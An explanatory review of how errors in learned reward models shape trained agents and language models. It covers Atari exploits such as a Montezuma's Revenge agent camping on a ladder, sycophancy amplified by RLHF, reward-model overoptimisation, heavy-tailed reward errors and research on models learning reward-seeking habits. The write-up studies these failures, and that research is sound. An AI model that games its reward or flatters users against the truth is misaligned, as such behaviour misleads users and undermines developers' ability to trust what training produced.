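Atari games and simulated robotics tasks come with a score that can serve as the ground-truth reward. Researchers can hide the score from an agent, train it on a learned reward, and then use the score to measure how well it did. They can also train another agent directly on the score to see what the same algorithm achieves without the learned reward's errors.

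In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared three groups of agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The first group trained on the score. The second trained on a reward model fitted to *synthetic labels*, which a program produced by choosing the clip with more points from each pair. The third trained on a reward model fitted to the choices of people, mostly contractors who had read a short description of the task. If an agent trained on synthetic labels learns the wrong thing, the fault must be in the reward model or the policy training, because no human judged the clips.

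The policy and the reward model learned at the same time. As the policy trained, the system picked pairs of one- or two-second clips, favouring pairs for which several copies of the reward model gave conflicting predictions. A person chose the better clip, the reward model learned from that choice, and the policy continued training on the updated reward. People saw new behaviour as it emerged, although they judged less than 1% of it. They spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task.

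### Where the learned reward did as well or better

With 700 comparisons, agents trained on the learned rewards did nearly as well on all eight robotics tasks as agents trained on the score. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model was a useful shaping reward because it gives positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages varied actions might explain the difference instead.

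Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right. The instructions told contractors comparing two clips to prefer the robot that stood upright and, if both or neither did, the one moving faster to the right. A robot can earn reward for standing upright at every step, so the agent could have learned just to stand. It probably didn't because people still chose the faster robot when both were upright. The score also contained a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but this was less useful.

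In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so training on the score gave it little to learn from and stalled. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent more to learn from, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) supports the view that Enduro was difficult because of policy training. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agent with an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, rather than with a policy gradient method. With synthetic labels and no other help, the agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro, while Christiano and colleagues' agent scored about 0 with a similar number of labels.

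Ibarz and colleagues' main method also used recordings of an expert player, which the agent imitated before and during training. They fitted the reward model to up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the game score in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), but worse in the other seven games. The comparison is unequal because the game score gives feedback at every step.

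The largest gap was in Seaquest, where the agent scored 500 when trained on the learned reward and 12,400 when trained on the game's own score. With the learned reward, it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the agent and substituted a small penalty. Staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies, which made up for the penalty. The best behavior under the training reward had therefore changed, largely because of the hand-written penalty. Comparisons added a second problem, because a choice between 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model therefore underestimated how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

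### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons before the policy had learned anything. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

The labels in this test were synthetic, so human error cannot explain the rallies. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so the reward model presumably learned more about losing than about winning from the early clips. If it penalised lost points but gave no reward for won ones, an endless rally would score at least as well as winning and would avoid the risk of losing the next point. The best policy under the learned reward would then differ from the best policy under the true reward. Christiano and colleagues say the model had captured only part of the true reward, which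 fits this account, but they don't report how it scored a winning player.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the same weakness with reward models that had learned throughout a successful run. They froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, although training should have been easier with a complete reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

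Marklund and colleagues describe what happened in two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping to catch him. Sometimes it did jump, but it missed.

Both agents could collect these rewards repeatedly. The learned reward rose as the game score fell, so the reward model rated the exploit above the agent's earlier, better play. This suggests that the best behavior under the learned reward differed from the best behavior in the game, rather than that training had stalled. The evidence is incomplete because Ibarz and colleagues show one run per game and don't report how the frozen models rated the successful agents they came from.

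The cause is less clear. Marklund and colleagues see the ladder as a case of people rewarding a promising position. But a program probably supplied the choices, because Ibarz and colleagues selected the best of several runs and repeated only the runs with synthetic labels. A program that counts the points within each clip wouldn't favor a position because it might lead to points later.

Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the behavior to the reward model getting the timing of rewards slightly wrong. Suppose a key is worth 1 point, and every clip in which the agent gets it also shows the ten steps before. A reward model that gives 1 for the key makes the same predictions about those clips as one that gives 0.1 for each of the ten steps. Under the second model, an agent that waits at the top of the ladder for 1,000 steps could earn 100. Clips that end just before the agent gets the key would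 expose the error, but random sampling may produce few of them.

Some runs also included automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above early clips of the agent. Such labels could teach the model to reward the top of the ladder just because the expert had been there. Ibarz and colleagues don't state whether the frozen models came from those runs.

Exploits of this kind didn't last when the reward model kept learning. Once the agent spent much of its time on an exploit, the labeller saw clips of it and could mark them as worse than clips in which the agent scored points. The score still sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

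### Errors that come from people

New feedback cannot correct an error that people keep making. To isolate such errors, Ibarz and colleagues compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on synthetic ones. They used the same method for both and collected labels throughout training. The agents trained on human labels did better only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

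In Pong and Breakout, the labeller prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the resulting reward, it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The labeller's choices led directly to this easily repeated reward for the wrong behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues' account implies that the learned reward changed which way of playing was optimal, although they don't report the learned reward for either one.

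In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller tried to help by marking down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death. The agent became passive. Staying still may have been the best policy under the learned reward, or the agent may have learned to avoid dying before it found anything worth the risk. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

Careless mistakes also contributed. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at similar rates to synthetic labels, scores fell only slightly in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

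The instructions told contractors to judge only what happened in each clip, but the labels show that they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. Marklund and colleagues' theory fits these cases better than it fits those with frozen models, because here people did reward what looked promising. The same habit helped in Enduro. Whether it helps presumably depends on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward without making further progress.

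People can also misjudge a clip because of the camera angle, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. If real and apparent grasps looked identical before the fix, the learned reward's optimum included both, as with the kitchen robot that hid the crumbs. OpenAI doesn't report the learned scores, so the optimum may instead have changed.

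### Rewards from matching images to instructions

Developers can also get a learned reward without asking anyone to compare clips. A *vision-language model* converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and matching images and sentences get similar embeddings. The reward is the *cosine similarity* between the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour and that of an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". This similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

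Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested learned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent has to touch objects in the right order. They based their reward models on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. They trained CLIP further on expert play with matching instructions, using about 80,000 examples each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The experiments are therefore evidence about errors in learned rewards, but not about rewards learned from human comparisons.

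An expert's walkthrough supplied the instructions one at a time, and the system moved to the next once the agent had earned 2 points for the current one. The reward model Pixl2R used only the latest image, while ELLM- used a series of images. Huang and colleagues compared both with a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for observing something new. All the agents used PPO. The scores measure how reliably the agents completed the subtasks and can be compared only within each column.

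| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three environments, agents did better with no extra reward than with either similarity reward alone, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was tiny. The clearest harm was in Minigrid, where adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus reduced the result from 55.5 to 17.3. The Crafter results are weaker evidence because the instructions themselves hindered the agents. The instructions gave a fixed route to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

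Huang and colleagues blame false positive rewards. The reward models gave high scores to clips played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to behaviour that completed only half of a two-part instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They tended to favour the easiest actions that earned reward, such as moving in a certain direction, over complex, well-timed ones.

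High accuracy on expert play did not prevent this. In Crafter, about 98% of the models' rewards on test data were correct, but agents in training reached situations unlike those in the data. In Minigrid, the models also missed many real successes, so false positives may not explain all of the harm there.

It is unclear from these results whether the rewards changed which behavior was optimal or stalled training. An agent that only appears to follow an instruction can earn the same 2 points as one that does follow it, and might earn them sooner. Huang and colleagues don't report how much reward a successful expert would have received.

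The proposed remedy rewards the agent once for each instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold that about 90% of correct examples pass. A second change reduces the reward for instructions that the model has recently matched very often. In Minigrid, the one-time reward raised Pixl2R's result from 12.4 to 31.2, and adding the second change raised it to 37.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two changes did little without the novelty bonus, but with it they reached 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, the second change hurt performance because an agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive. The remedy makes the reward both stricter and impossible to collect repeatedly, so the gains don't show which of the two mattered more.

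### False positives and false negatives

A *false negative* is a missing reward for behaviour that did accomplish the task. To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that rewarded the agent for reaching each subgoal. In one version, they removed the rewards for a percentage of the subgoals. In the other, they kept all of these rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The small added rewards did more harm than the missing ones. But a tenth of the map contains many more places than a tenth of the subgoals, so the version with added rewards had many more errors.

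Their theoretical argument uses *heuristic-guided reinforcement learning*, a method by Cheng and colleagues (2021). A heuristic $h(s)$ is an estimate of the value of state $s$. The method adds part of it to the reward and gives less weight to later rewards:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The heuristic stands in for distant rewards that the agent now largely ignores.

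A false positive makes the heuristic too high. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent appears to be 10 steps from the goal, the heuristic is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If it actually needs 50 steps because it has to go back and repeat an instruction, the true value is about 0.61.

The difference between the best policy's return and the agent's has two parts. One is how far the agent falls short of the best policy under the altered reward. The other, the *bias*, comes from altering the reward, and Cheng and colleagues proved that it is at most

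$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value under the original reward and $\tilde V^*$ is the best under the altered one. The first sum follows the best policy, $\pi^*$, and grows when the heuristic is too low. The second follows the agent's own policy, $\pi$, and grows when the heuristic is too high.

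Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic *pessimistic* if, in every state, some action's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least as large as the estimate for the current state. Then $h$ never exceeds $\tilde V^*$, so the second sum cannot be positive and only the first can add to the bias. Huang and colleagues point out that a single overestimate can break this condition. The second sum also depends on which states the agent visits, so an agent attracted to overestimated states will visit them more often and make the sum larger.

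This gives a reason to worry more about false positives, but it doesn't prove they always do more harm. The formula gives only the maximum bias, and a higher maximum doesn't mean the actual bias is higher. False negatives also increase the first sum. The argument assumes that particular states show whether the agent has completed an instruction, and it builds the heuristic from the true value of those states, which a reward model doesn't have access to. In the training procedure Huang and colleagues give for their experiments, the agent receives the similarity score directly instead of this heuristic.

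### Rewarding the last instruction first

The clearest case of stalled training comes from another of Huang and colleagues' experiments in Montezuma's Revenge, in which agents had to get through three rooms and leave by a certain door. A program with access to the character's position again supplied the rewards. In the table, learning speed is the area under the curve of total reward, so higher values mean faster learning.

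| Extra rewards | Learning speed | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last row, the agent could earn the reward for a later instruction without completing the earlier ones. It kept trying to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", although it didn't have the key. Following every instruction would still have earned the highest total reward, but the agent learned to pursue the easier reward, and the novelty bonus usually did not stop this.

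The small rewards near each target are harder to classify. The agent could earn them by falling off a cliff close to where it was supposed to go, and it visited such dead ends more often. Huang and colleagues don't compare the total reward for visiting these dead ends with the total for reaching the exit.

They treat training with only the novelty bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since the agent receives no instruction rewards, and conclude that false positives are worse. But the agent in the first row also received no instruction rewards, and it always failed, while correct instruction rewards alone led to success in every run. Missing rewards did little harm only when the novelty bonus gave the agent another reason to explore.

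## Why a small error in a learned reward can move a language model far

Unlike the game agents, a language model can already write fluently when reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting behaviour. Training therefore mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, rather than finding new behaviour. In an idealised case, researchers can calculate that change exactly.

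### The best policy under a KL penalty

We write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ moves a tiny amount of probability $\delta$ from answer $a$ to answer $b$. Its average reward changes by $\delta\,[r(b) - r(a)]$. The penalty changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

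At the best policy, no such move helps in either direction, so the two changes are equal for every pair of answers. The quantity $r(y) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ must therefore be the same for all answers, which gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{\lambda r(y')}.$$

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares this reweighting to economists' logit models of choice, with the KL penalty discouraging movement away from a baseline. PPO approximates the formula well only if training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough.

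### A common trait and a rare one

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to every answer with a certain trait, and that answers with and without the trait otherwise have the same distribution of rewards. Under the formula, the odds of the trait then rise by a factor of $e^{\lambda b}$, which is about 7.4 when $\lambda b = 2$. A trait found in 30% of the starting model's answers rises to 76%, because its odds go from 0.43 to 3.17. A trait found in 0.1% of them rises to only 0.7%.

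A rare good trait is at a disadvantage even if the reward model gives it a larger bonus. With three times the bonus, its odds rise by a factor of $e^6$, or about 403, but it still appears in only 29% of answers. The table shows how this depends on the strength of optimisation.

| $\lambda b$ | Starts at 30%, bonus $b$ | Starts at 0.1%, bonus $b$ | Starts at 0.1%, bonus $3b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
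| 1 | 54% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 89% |
| 4 | 96% | 5% | 99% |

In this calculation, a reward is "easy" if the starting policy already earns it often. The formula doesn't include repeated collection or how easily a cue can be detected, though ease of detection may affect which traits get a bonus when developers fit the reward model.

The common trait's advantage is also limited. Equal bonuses multiply the odds of both traits by the same factor, but the rare trait's frequency grows more in relative terms, about sevenfold compared with two and a half times for the common trait. The common trait stands out because 46 more answers in every hundred now contain it. If the rare trait's bonus is three times as large, the rare trait overtakes the common one once $\lambda b$ passes about 3.

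Running the same training for longer would change none of this, because stalled training isn't the cause. A weaker penalty would make the rare good trait more common, but it would also push the common bad trait closer to 100%.

### How fast a trait spreads

If $\lambda$ rises gradually from zero, the formula traces a path from the starting model to the optimised one. Differentiating it shows that each answer's probability changes at the rate $\pi_\lambda(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. For any trait with score $s(y)$, adding up over all answers gives

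$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(s, r).$$

The trait's average level changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. For a trait with bonus $b$ and current frequency $p$, this covariance is $b\,p(1-p)$, which is $0.21b$ at a frequency of 30% and about $0.001b$ at 0.1%. Even with three times the bonus, a trait at 0.1% at first spreads 70 times more slowly than one at 30%.

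Under the simplified policy gradient, which can stall around a mediocre answer, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. A better answer that starts out rare can therefore become less likely relative to a worse one. Along the reweighting path, the logit grows with the reward alone, so the best answer always becomes more likely relative to the mediocre one, though starting frequency still matters.

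*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version that holds for any training step. It replaces the reward with the ratio $\omega$, an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, its average level changes by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a small step along the reweighting path, $\omega$ rises linearly with the reward, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$ is proportional to the covariance between the reward and the trait. In a real network, a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, so $\omega$ may not follow the reward closely.

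A trait can covary with the reward even if the reward doesn't depend on it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only a hidden quality score and tracked a trait that was more common among either the good answers or the bad ones. The trait rose in the first case and fell in the second.

They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. Models whose training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time ended up barely affected by them.

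When suggestions are right half the time, a policy that always follows them earns half the available reward, so doing the arithmetic would have earned more. This looks like stalled training under an accurate reward, although a model this small may not have been able to learn the arithmetic in 100 updates.

The covariances, summed over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change in how much the suggestions influenced the models. The close match confirms that Soubki and colleagues can estimate the covariance from samples, but it is weak support for any theory of training, because the equation is true by definition and computing $\omega$ requires the model from after the step. They therefore describe the equation as a form of accounting and leave forecasting to later work.

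Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is meant to measure the separate pressures behind such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework and reports tests on several training set-ups and models. One prediction is that, with the same computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward.

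*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than other habits and still dominate after training, as long as training is varied enough. Over 1,000 updates, a habit that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to grow if that is the only environment, but only 10 if there are 100. A habit that works everywhere gets 1,000 chances either way. If the same reasoning applies to reward models, an error that scores flattery too highly on every subject would have an advantage that its starting frequency doesn't reflect.

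### From a rater's bias to a model that agrees too much

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace sycophancy from the raters to the trained policy. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

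Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of such pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If every pair shows the same preference, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $(0.6/0.4)^\lambda$. With a KL weight of 0.2, $\lambda$ is 5 and the factor is 7.6. A model that started out agreeing 30% of the time then ends up agreeing 76% of the time, well above the raters' 60%, although neither the fitting nor the training went wrong.

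Preferences vary from pair to pair, so Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, then average across pairs. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

The kind of answer that wins most comparisons doesn't always get the higher average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, because the strong preference in the tenth kind outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. The reward model therefore gives corrections a higher reward on average.

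A reward model that doesn't fit the raters perfectly can still inherit their bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward difference is at least the average log-odds minus $\epsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\epsilon$ is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and $\delta$ is a margin that keeps both the real and the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is 0.22, and a bias of at least 0.41 survives. With the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the correction is about 2, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any bias survives.

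Training on the fitted reward changes the frequency of agreement from $p$ by exactly

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the starting model's average of $e^{\lambda r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average among correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger. The factor $p(1-p)$ protects a model that is already sure of the facts. If it agreed with false beliefs only 1% of the time, the same 60–40 bias would raise that to 7%.

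Under weak optimisation, whether $m_1$ or $m_0$ is larger depends on which group has the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 10. The corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. Starting from an even split, agreement falls slightly to 49% when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but rises to 99% when $\lambda$ is 1.

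These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a policy that reaches the ideal reweighting. The theory also doesn't explain why raters would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but haven't tested this.

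They tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and compared the average scores. Agreeing answers averaged higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how far the policy shifts on each kind of prompt.

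To check the direction of the shift, they used *best-of-N* selection, which draws $N$ answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the average favoured it and fell on the rest. They had measured the averages on answers from a different model, so this result wasn't guaranteed. But they used the same reward model to measure the averages and to select the answers, so the experiment tests the mathematics more than it tests RLHF training.

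### When an error leaves quality alone

A large error doesn't always make answers worse. Gans writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of an answer's real quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

The reweighting formula multiplies the starting probability of each quality level $q$ by $e^{\lambda\alpha q}$ and by the average of $e^{\lambda(1-\alpha)s}$ among answers of that quality. If the spurious feature $s$ is unrelated to quality, that average is the same at every level and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The feature becomes much more common in the policy's answers, but quality improves just as it would if the reward were $\alpha q$ alone.

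A reward might give an answer 0.25 for being accurate and another 1.5 for being long, with $\lambda = 2$. Before training, 30% of answers are long and 68% are accurate. If long and short answers are equally accurate, training makes nearly all answers long and raises accuracy to 78%. If instead 40% of long answers and 80% of short ones are accurate, training with the same rewards lowers accuracy to 57%. The error has the same size and frequency in both cases, and only its relation to quality differs. The outcome also depended on that relation in Egashira and colleagues' runs with rewarded word sequences.

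### The rise and fall of the real reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of what happens as optimisation gets stronger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the ground truth and had it label comparisons in place of people. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels and optimised language models against the proxies, using either best-of-N or PPO. The proxy score kept rising while the ground-truth score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*.

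With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves described the gain in ground-truth reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For example, if $a = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the best-of-N gain peaks at $d = 2.5$ and falls to zero at $d = 5$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the ground-truth reward reached at a given distance from the starting model, so the penalty acted much like stopping early.

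*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons, without training a separate reward model. Quality deteriorated as the policies moved further from the starting model, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for any fixed level of average error on the data, some realistic data distributions still allow the optimised policy to do badly. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points and is otherwise exact. Its average error is only 0.001, but if all answers would otherwise score the same, reweighting with $\lambda = 1$ makes the overrated answer appear 69% of the time.

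The curves don't show which errors the policies exploited. They could rise and fall whether a policy drifts into common bad behaviors or finds a few rare, greatly overrated answers.

### Extreme errors against common ones

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed the case in which rare, greatly overrated answers dominate. They call an error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a larger error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. They prove that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model while being no more useful than that model.

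Suppose the chance of an error above $M$ is $1/M^2$, and a policy is trained to raise its average error by at least 1 point. It can do this by giving answers with errors above 10 a total probability of 10%, at a KL divergence of about 0.14, or by giving answers with errors above 1,000 a total probability of 0.1%, at a divergence of only 0.006. The larger the errors it favors, the less the policy has to change. In the second case it answers as before 99.9% of the time, so its real quality barely changes, but its proxy score rises as much as in the first.

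If the chance of an error above $M$ is $e^{-M}$ instead, this trick stops working, because the divergence rises from about 0.7 for errors above 10 to almost 1 for errors above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high real quality. Gans's formula is consistent with this result, because an independent error cancels if the average of $e^{\lambda(1-\alpha)s}$ is finite. With heavy-tailed errors, that average is infinite and the reweighting formula has no solution.

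This is a competing explanation of which behaviors policies end up with. If heavy-tailed errors determine the outcome, developers can learn little from how often the starting model shows a bad habit, and they should look for the reward model's most extreme mistakes.

Under the reweighting formula, an answer with starting probability $p$ becomes as likely as all others together when $\lambda$ times its bonus reaches about $\ln(1/p)$. This threshold is 6.9 for an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, 13.8 for one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. The two accounts differ on whether bonuses grow faster than this threshold as answers get rarer. If they do, extreme errors dominate, and if they grow more slowly, common errors do.

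The available evidence suggests, though not decisively, that common errors move current language models more than rare, very large ones do. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Actual training also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it, and a run that draws 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of sampling a given one-in-a-million answer. Even with exact gradients, Shang and colleagues' result on improbable outputs implies that errors on such answers have a limited effect in short training. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so an error of 1,000 points helps an answer no more than an error just large enough to rank it first.

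### Why accuracy says little about what training will do

If the damage depends on where an error falls, a reward model's overall accuracy should poorly predict how well the trained policy performs. Shang and colleagues tested this with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model against each reward model three times, using a policy gradient method on a standard set of prompts. Another reward model, not used in training, served as the ground truth.

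They then compared the gain in ground-truth reward with each reward model's *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer highest. The rank correlation was below 0.4 for all four language models. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average, since training usually doesn't make such an answer more likely. This version typically had higher correlations, but they also stayed below 0.4. Some correlations in the test were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, was much less informative than accuracy on the training prompts.

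Another version gave more weight to comparisons between answers that the language model was likely to write, and it didn't consistently help. This seems to count against the idea that errors on common answers do the most harm. But the test was weak, because Shang and colleagues used the average probability per token to avoid penalising long answers. If one 100-token answer is 1,000 times as likely as another, its probability per token is only 7% higher, so the weighting hardly distinguished common answers from rare ones.

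Accuracy does not measure how strongly a reward model separates the answers that the policy gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the rewards vary little under the current policy, policy gradient learns slowly however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore work worse for training than a less accurate one. A reward model can also work well for one language model and poorly for another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy gives.

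The covariance identity gives the rate at which the ground-truth reward rises along the reweighting path. This rate is the covariance between the ground truth and the proxy, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose the ground truth has a standard deviation of 1. A proxy with perfect correlation and a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it at a rate of 0.1. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1 raises it six times as fast, at least at first. GRPO removes some of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers.

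Errors contribute to the variance of a learned reward, so high variance is not a sign of a good reward model either. A bonus of $b$ for a useless trait in 30% of answers adds $0.21b^2$ to the variance, if the trait is unrelated to the rest of the reward. A bonus of $3b$ for a valuable trait in 0.1% of answers adds only about $0.009b^2$.

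## Which signals language models pick up from learned rewards

How far a trait spreads during training depends on how common it was at the start, how much extra reward it earns and how it relates to quality. A trained model's traits alone are therefore not enough to conclude that training favoured an easy signal.

### Two cues and a correct reward

Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. They planted the cues themselves, which gave them unusually tight control. The model was supposed to write in a positive tone when the prompt contained the target cue and in a negative tone when it didn't. Training prompts contained either both the target cue and an irrelevant cue or neither, except for counterexamples the researchers sometimes added, which contained only the irrelevant cue. Without counterexamples, the model could earn the full reward by following either cue.

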